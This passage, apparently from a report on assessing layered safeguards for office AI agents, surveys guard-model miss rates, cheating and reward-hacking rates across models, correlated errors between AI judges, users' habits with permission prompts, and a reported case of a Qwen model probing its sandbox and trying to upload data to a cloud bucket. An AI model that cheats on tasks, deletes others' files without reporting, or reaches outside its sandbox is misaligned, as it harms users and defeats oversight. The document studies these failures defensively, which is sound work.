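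There is little evidence on guards small enough to run on a laptop. *RAIL Guard* includes a "basic mode", which uses lightweight classifiers and simple checks, and a "deep mode", in which a large model reasons about each output. When Verma and colleagues scored 4,276 written answers in both modes, the correlation between the scores was 0.456, so either score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The comparison did not include tool calls, and no human study has established which mode is more accurate. But the weak agreement is reason enough not to apply a miss rate measured on a large hosted guard to a small local one.

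### How often agents create demands

To turn a PFD into a yearly accident rate, an office also needs to know how often its agent will propose something harmful. Some of the best current evidence comes from tests of cheating. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

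Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

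| Model | Runs with cheating | Can run on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | No |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | No |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | No |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | No |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The estimates are very uncertain (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not nearly enough to explain differences this large.

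The results for the open-weight models matter most to an isolated office, because it can't use the others. If it gives its agent 50 tasks a year that offer a similar temptation to cheat, it should expect 0.4 demands a year with GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 to 22 with an open-weight model. A guard with a PFD of 0.1 would reduce those 8 to 22 demands to between 0.8 and 2.2 harmful actions a year, which is still more than the hosted model would attempt without a guard. This difference is relevant to any office that is considering full isolation but could lawfully use a hosted model under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

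These rates can't serve directly as demands per task in a LOPA. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to give agents an opportunity to cheat, which most office tasks don't offer, and some cheating wastes time without harming anything. The rates are better evidence of how models compare than of how often a given office will have trouble.

Measuring cheating also requires judgement. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI used an AI monitor to find these attempts, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

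Cheating can spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

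If a guard blocks a bad action but leaves it in a shared log, the next agent to read the log may get the idea. An office with several agents should keep blocked actions in a log that only people can read.

### How many tests support a claim

Suppose a guard really does miss one dangerous action in ten. Its chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. If an office submits 29 dangerous actions and the guard catches them all, the office can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is no worse than 0.1, because a worse guard would have passed less than one time in twenty. In general, for a claimed PFD of p, the number of tests n has to satisfy:

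(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small values of p, n comes to about 3 ÷ p. One miss raises the requirement by more than half.

| Claimed PFD | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Only demands, meaning dangerous actions the guard should block, count as tests, so 3,000 ordinary tasks without an incident may be no evidence about the guard. The office has to submit dangerous actions itself, with the tools disconnected so that any the guard misses do no damage. One person could write 29 such actions in an afternoon. For 2,995, the office would need software to generate them, and it might produce only 50 distinct ideas, repeated with different file names.

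A test in which the agent resists the attack by itself doesn't count either. Anthropic commissioned the evaluator Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Without the protection of auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but its classifier had almost nothing to stop, so this result is hardly any evidence about the classifier's PFD. The same tests are more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which gives a candidate PFD of about 0.31.

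A PFD is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee how a guard will perform next year. A guard with a PFD of exactly 0.01 has a 63% chance of missing at least one of the next 100 dangerous actions. A more practical measure is the chance that software will handle a chosen number of future demands without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest value of this chance given an assessor's stated beliefs and the test results.

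### Tests that resemble real use

The numbers in the table hold only if the test cases occur in the same proportions as real demands. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, its accuracy would be 90.7%.

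Anthropic's classifier can be treated the same way. If nine in ten of an office's dangerous actions were data leaks and the rest were overeager actions, the overall PFD would be about 0.07, and with the proportions reversed it would be about 0.16. An isolated office sees too few incidents to know its own proportions, so it's more practical to test each kind of accident separately. The office then doesn't need to know how often leaks happen relative to deletions, though it still has to guess what a typical deletion looks like.

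### When tests are not independent

Tests are independent if, once the PFD is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the next. The 720 attacks in the prompt-injection evaluation were 72 scenarios repeated ten times. If every repetition counted as a new test, 720 attacks without a success would support a failure rate of about 0.004 for the whole system. If the repetitions added no information, the figure would be about 0.04. The right figure is probably between the two, since agents don't always behave the same way when a scenario is repeated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency between repeated runs as a separate quality that an average success rate doesn't show.

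Conservative Bayesian inference allows for such doubts. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible PFD and updates these probabilities as results arrive. Few people can justify that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable complete set of probabilities consistent with them.

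Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, apply this method to a nuclear plant's protection system with a target PFD of 0.0001. Their model uses one probability for a failure and another for a failure following a failure. If the second probability is 1, every test repeats the first test's result, so a thousand tests provide no more information than one. They assume an assessor who gives this kind of positive correlation a probability of only 5%. As tests without a failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak, then eventually falls towards zero.

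A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. An assessor is 70% sure that a guard misses one dangerous action in 100 (a PFD of 0.01) and 30% sure that it misses one in five. The assessor also allows a 5% chance that both the guard misses one in five and all the tests are effectively the same test. In that case, the guard has an 80% chance of passing every test, however many there are. The last column replaces the guard with a simple rule that the assessor is 70% sure is perfect.

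| Tests without a miss | Confidence in the guard, if the assessor trusts the tests | Confidence in the guard, with a 5% doubt about the tests | Confidence in the simple rule, with the same doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 20 | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 95% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 46% | 95% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 95% |

A guard that misses one action in a hundred should miss at least one in 500 tests. If it misses none, the more likely explanation is that the tests can't reveal a miss, perhaps because they are too easy or because the person marking them doesn't recognise a failure. A perfect record raises no such doubt about a perfect rule, because the assessor would expect one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) draws the same contrast between software that might be free of faults and software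 that almost certainly isn't, such as that of a self-driving car. A guard model is clearly in the second group.

A few isolated failures can then be more reassuring than none, because they show that the tests can find failures, though each one also adds considerably to the testing required. Improving the tests is the easier remedy for an office. It should base them on many different ideas, clear the agent's memory between them, include some that it expects the guard to miss, and have a second person check the marking.

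### What an update does to the evidence

Test results apply to the version tested. Salako and Zhao assume in their model that the chance of failure stays constant, and they note that the model can't represent updates that add or remove faults. An assessor can apply some of the old evidence to a new version, but only with good grounds to believe that the new version is no worse.

With AI models, it is hard to find grounds for assuming that an upgrade is safe. In the *RAIL Guard* experiment, GPT-5.3 carried out unsafe actions in 16.8% of runs without a guard, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2, so upgrading would have roughly doubled the demands on every safety layer. An office that looked only at written answers might have thought the upgrade safe, because GPT-5.3 gave fewer unsatisfactory ones (9.4% against 17.0%). Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models and found that large gains in ability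 had brought only small gains in reliability.

Updating the guard can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the auto mode classifier, Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

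Test results can stay valid longer in an isolated office than for a hosted model that its provider revises every few months, because a downloaded model doesn't change until somebody replaces it. The office should keep its set of dangerous test actions and rerun all of them whenever it changes the agent, the guard, the guard's instructions or the available tools.

### How much credit a guard can earn

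A guard that passes at least 29 varied and realistic tests for one kind of accident could reasonably be assigned a PFD of 0.1 for that kind. This is also the most credit that the process industry gives to protection not built to its safety standard. By current evidence, 0.1 is slightly optimistic, since Anthropic's much larger classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands and 17% of overeager actions. For overeager actions, 0.2 or 0.3 seems a safer assumption. When the danger comes from misreading vague instructions, the stress test gives little reason to claim any credit.

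A small local guard that nobody has tested on tool calls should have a PFD of 1 in the calculation. It may still be worth running, because it will probably stop something, but the office shouldn't relax any other limit because of it. Even a tested guard should get less credit if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

Attackers who adapt to a guard defeat it far more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. The office should therefore assume that the guard provides no protection in any scenario that begins with a deliberate attack, and it has to meet its target with limits that hold however persuasive the attacker's text is, such as a blocked network or a bank's transfer cap.

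## Experiments on whether layers fail together

Researchers can measure whether separately made safeguards share their mistakes, and they first did so with ordinary programs, decades before language models.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in 1978, several people write the same program separately and the programs vote on each answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, two of three programs will hardly ever be wrong on the same input. By the mid-1980s, engineers had built systems on this assumption. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

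Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before all the programs ran on the same million random inputs. A reference program supplied the correct answers.

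Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from the two universities also failed together, so a shared teacher can't explain the shared failures. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these two faults to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and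 of geometry. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused these critics of misdescribing it. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, not that it never works.

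### The same task, given to coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts at the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

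| In a million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | 115.36 |

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two others failed on the same ten. The 18 included programs in all three languages and from several agent systems.

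Most of these failures came from two of the specification's 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller when the points are nearly in a line. This was a mistake about geometry, but two other conditions were ambiguous because they allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the program has to use.

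Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of the fall in the mean comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean would fall only from about 173 to 136. Any group containing two of the 18 programs still failed on all 419 inputs. Voting protects well against one bad program, but not against a mistake that most of the group shares. The acceptance test also gave little protection, because a fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of showing up in 200 tests.

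Any one safety layer can usually block an action without a majority vote. If any disagreement had stopped the system, as on the Airbus, only groups made up entirely of the 18 faulty programs, about 5% of all groups, could have failed unnoticed on those inputs. Under majority voting, 31% failed. Stopping at any disagreement would cause more false alarms, however, since one faulty program could stop the system by itself.

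A single missile-defence problem is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. They calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that gain it delivered in practice. Groups of three that mixed models achieved 44% of the gain, while groups from a single model achieved 27%. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all.

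No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair had a reliability of 0.97, but one of its two models reached 0.98 alone. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs that failed in different ways could share a cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of the same misunderstanding.

### When two models are wrong together

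In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did this 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

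Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the second, the only leaderboard where Kim and colleagues could check this effect. But using models from different developers does not guarantee that their errors will differ. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

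Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy, because two good models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 91%, their score is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

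Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). An office that uses one Qwen model to check another should expect some of the same leniency.

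For a guard, the number that matters most is how often both models accept something they should reject. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this in November with 15 open-weight models, the kind an isolated office can run. They gave pairs of models the same false claims and counted how often both accepted one. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

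chance that both accept = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the rate of shared errors expected if the two models erred independently, and the second is the extra overlap. Choosing the two models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' verdicts, shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an owner learns far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the two models.

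Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

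### Whether more capable models err more alike

Two studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On the first leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often. Sharing a developer had a much smaller effect. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers.

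Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite when models wrote programs. Weaker models tended to make the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, while stronger models avoided these and made mistakes that differed more from one another. Both findings may be right, because choosing among fixed options is a different task from writing a program. None of the three studies included the strongest models of late 2026, so the trend could have changed since.

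Better models can still make a safer pair even if their errors become more similar. Two models that each err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong 8.8% of the time. If each errs only 5% of the time but the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong 3.1% of the time. Multiplying the error rates would give 4% for the first pair and 0.25% for the second, which underestimates the second pair's joint rate by a larger factor. An office that upgrades its models should therefore expect fewer shared failures, but should rely even less on multiplied error rates to estimate them.

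Researchers also disagree about how much of the overlap comes from some cases being harder than others. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall from independent voting. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared jailbreak defences and found that difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among those that were not guard models. An agent's owner suffers the same joint failures either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If hard cases are the cause, replacing a guard with another of similar ability won't help much, and it makes more sense to keep the agent away from actions that are hard to judge.

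### From questions and programs to actions

These results don't translate directly into a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Kim and colleagues' 60%, for example, is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not the chance that a guard misses an action. Two guards that are both wrong always agree, because a guard has only two possible verdicts. The figure is evidence that models are alike, but it doesn't measure how often both would let through a dangerous command.

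Experiments on programs and quiz questions also leave out much of what makes actions hard to judge. Whether a deletion is harmful can depend on what the user meant, what is in the folder and whether a backup exists. The programs failed on random inputs, but an attacker would look for the 419 inputs and use only those.

The overlap between an agent's errors and its guard's could be larger than any of these figures. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. A guard is often needed only because the agent has already misjudged something, and a similar guard is then more likely to misjudge it too. An office should therefore test its guard on mistakes its own agent has made, as well as on invented dangerous commands.

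*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports the experiment closest to the real task, using 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. A set of fixed rules and an AI judge both missed seven of them (1.3%), almost exactly the number expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions both missed 29 (5.2%), compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. The test actions were made up, some with an AI model, so these figures may not hold in an office.

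No experiment of this size could support a claim of extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. But if an office wants a joint PFD of 0.01, about 300 varied tests of all its layers together, without a joint miss, would support that figure directly, with no need to assume that the layers fail independently.

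### Choosing a second layer for an isolated agent

Suppose an isolated office has one guard, which misses 10% of dangerous actions, and is considering a second. The table is only a rough guide because it uses Gorbett and colleagues' correlations, which describe judgements of written claims.

| Second guard | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 10% |
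| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1% |

A second guard from another developer is worth having if the machine can run it, but it reduces misses about threefold rather than tenfold. A more accurate guard from the same family does slightly better. If memory is limited, it may be best to replace both guards with one that is larger and better. A guard from another developer also protects against a fault specific to one company's training, which a test of general knowledge would not reveal.

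Giving the second guard different information is promising but has less evidence behind it. Anthropic's permission classifier, for example, doesn't receive the documents that the agent reads. A guard could also receive a list of the files that a command would delete, so that an obscure option in the command no longer matters. But none of these experiments measured whether such a change makes errors less correlated. In a related test, Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to the models' internal activity instead of using their written answers. Shared errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the classifiers were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

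The evidence is best for a second layer that isn't a model. For every possible group of three AI judges, *Evaluate the Stack* counted how many of the group's misses an extra layer would stop. Summed over the four groups, fixed rules stopped 86 and a fourth judge stopped 22, if sending an action to a human reviewer counts as a miss. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself still stopped nine. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but stopped nothing new, because the judges already caught those cases. An office should therefore evaluate a new layer by what it catches that the others miss, not by its score alone.

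But rules only help with the actions they cover. On actions from unfamiliar kinds of work, the rules missed 53%, and their errors were no longer close to independent of the judges'. The office would need to write rules for its own tools and files before claiming that they add much protection.

A rule set and a guard can also share a specification. If the same person writes the rules and the guard's instructions, and forgets that client files are also in the email archive, neither layer will protect the archive. The risk grows if the office has a coding agent write the software for several safeguards, since programs by different agents in different languages made the same mistake about circles. Two people could independently list forbidden actions and then compare their lists, as some early N-version researchers did with two specifications before programming began.

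Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. An office could adapt this by asking two guards, in separate sessions, whether the user authorised an action and whether the action exceeds what the user authorised. If both guards answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake, and the harness should hold the action back. The check can't detect a consistent mistake, such as both guards wrongly answering yes to the first question and no to the second.

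## Field records of human approval and of agents acting unprompted

When a harness holds back a doubtful action, somebody has to decide whether it should go ahead. In an isolated office, that is nearly always the user who set the task, and often nobody else can see what the agent is doing. This user's approval may not be enough to make up for weaknesses in the other safeguards.

### When a person counts as a protective layer

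Process engineers count people as safety layers, and two of the three layers on the petrol tank depended on an operator. Engineers normally want a clear alarm, enough time to act on it, training in the response, and independence from whatever started the trouble. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) notes that companies' claims often cover only detecting the hazard, although a person, like any other layer, must also decide what to do and do it. The company also needs records showing that people do all three.

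Chambers lists three situations in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive does not count an operator as an independent safety layer: the operator acts through a device that belongs to another layer, learns of the danger only from the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. All three usually apply to a user who approves an agent's actions. The user refuses an action by pressing a button in the harness, learns about it from the harness's display, and is probably doing other work, since that is the reason for having an agent.

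| Condition | How a typical permission prompt compares |
|---|---|
| Clear alarm | Poor: the prompt looks much the same for harmless and dangerous actions |
| Enough time | Good: the harness waits until the user answers |
| Training | Varies: many office workers can't read a shell command |
| Independence | Poor: the user wrote the instruction that the agent may have misread |
| Records | Partial: a log shows what the user approved, but not whether the user read it |

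The agent's user is better off than the tank's operator on only one condition, time, because a paused agent usually does no harm, whereas a tank keeps filling. Independence is the hardest condition to fix. In Anthropic's internal exercise with the stolen passwords, the employee had pasted in the hostile instructions and would presumably have approved the resulting steps.

### What users do with permission prompts

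Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval is more informative. Users evidently read plans, though some rejections must be about taste rather than danger.

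A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. About half of active command-line users have written standing rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any code in Python or another general-purpose language, which in practice allows almost any action.

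Automatic approval seems to become more common with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may be approving fewer individual steps and instead watching for problems and stepping in when they see one. That is a reasonable way to supervise an hour of coding, but a user can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes a second.

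Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands planted among the prompts is the best measurement of people as a safety layer. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, which gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.86. Anthropic also gives enough figures to calculate how the testers' mistakes overlapped with those of its permission classifier on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
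|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If their misses had been independent, the testers and the classifier would both have missed about 100 commands, close to the actual 110. But the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding this kind of reviewer in an office that already had this classifier would lower its joint PFD from 0.110 to 0.104.

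Repetition explains part of the poor result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They let through about five in six even early on, before boredom could have had much effect, so asking less often would not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that someone judging a coding agent's request has to work out both what the command will do and whether it fits the task, and that a prompt doesn't ensure that they do either.

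Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it published them to explain why its classifier was replacing the prompts. The testers also worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which would tend to make people more careful. A lawyer with a client's files open might do better than 13.6%, but would need to reach 90% to meet a PFD of 0.1.

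Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

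Developers who know about the dangers don't seem to review agents' actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 68% were very or extremely concerned that agents might leak secrets. Of the 147 who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, so this difference doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes developers careless. Developers in safety-critical work also approved six of the seven kinds of action more readily than other developers did. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved actions without close review.

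### Getting more from the person

On this evidence, a layers of protection analysis (LOPA) should give routine approval a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1, or 0.9 at best. Human approval could earn more credit for a few irreversible actions, but only if the person checks them by separate means, as the petrol tank's field operator does. For a payment, the user could telephone the expert witness to confirm the account number instead of reading it off the agent's request. In a larger firm, a colleague who did not set the task could approve the transfer.

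An office could also copy the design of Anthropic's experiment as a proof test for its staff. Software would occasionally insert a request that looks dangerous but does nothing if the user approves it, and record the answer. At one request a week, 29 weeks without a miss would support a PFD of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The test would address the difficulty, raised by Chambers, of establishing that an operator stays as reliable as the original assessment assumed. Users would know that such requests exist, which might make them more attentive, and the office could keep that benefit by continuing the test indefinitely.

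Chambers' account of the Buncefield explosion suggests that people fit best when backed up by an automatic last layer that works without them. Before the accident, depots relied on operators both to control filling and to catch problems. Afterwards, operators kept both jobs, but the depots added such a layer.

### The Qwen upload attempt

Users expect most of the actions they approve, but an agent may also do something with no obvious connection to its task. The best-known record of this from 2026 is *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which the Canadian AI company Cohere published on October 26.

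Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released in August, on a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The task was to write a rule that detects when an attacker uses the file-transfer command curl to download a malicious script and then runs it. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the machine's settings for looking up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing.

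Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), citing The Register, adds that the reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that had never happened. Cohere concluded that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary". A user or guard model relying on the reasoning would have had no warning of the upload.

Nothing left Cohere's machine, because the sandbox had no route to the internet. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the command carried a fixed test string and none of the information the model had just gathered. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could still see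 up to 100 such calls.

To find the trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command hundreds of times and let it write the rest. Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of these completions, the model wrote an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%.

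Those percentages describe what the model writes after someone else has started a network command for it, so they don't indicate how often it would start one itself. The model made the original upload attempt without such help, but Cohere published only one trace of it, and KIberblick notes that the trace ends before the result of the call.

### Why the model might have done it

Cohere could not tell whether the attempt was a leftover from training or had been built in deliberately. Most outside researchers who commented thought a leftover was more likely. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that companies train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for completing tasks. If those simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model could learn to do so by default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said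 the company had seen its own models pick up strange habits in training.

Some security specialists thought the model was just testing its detection rule. Someone who writes such a rule may well run a harmless version of the attack to see what it leaves in the logs. This explains the use of curl but doesn't explain the upload very well, because the rule was meant to detect a script being downloaded and then run.

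There is no evidence of a deliberate channel to Alibaba. Franzen sent a request to the same bucket and was told it did not exist, though somebody could have removed it after the test. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of a sceptic who read the released traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. The addresses in the follow-up tests also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts.

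Cohere sells its own models to governments as an alternative to foreign ones, and its post promotes them, so it gains if officials come to distrust Qwen. It also published no results from other models under the same conditions, so nobody can say whether Qwen is unusual. Cohere did release the trace and a script for repeating the follow-up tests, which makes its account easier to check than most vendors' warnings. Alibaba had not responded when these reports appeared.

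KIberblick argues that an owner hardly needs to know who is right, because an agent should not be able to reach an upload address that nobody has approved. That is sound advice about safeguards, but the cause still matters in a LOPA. Testing can estimate the rate of an accidental habit, at least for similar tasks. A deliberate mechanism could wait for a particular date or kind of file, in which case a low average rate in someone else's tests would be no guide to the owner's risk.

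### What users found in their own logs

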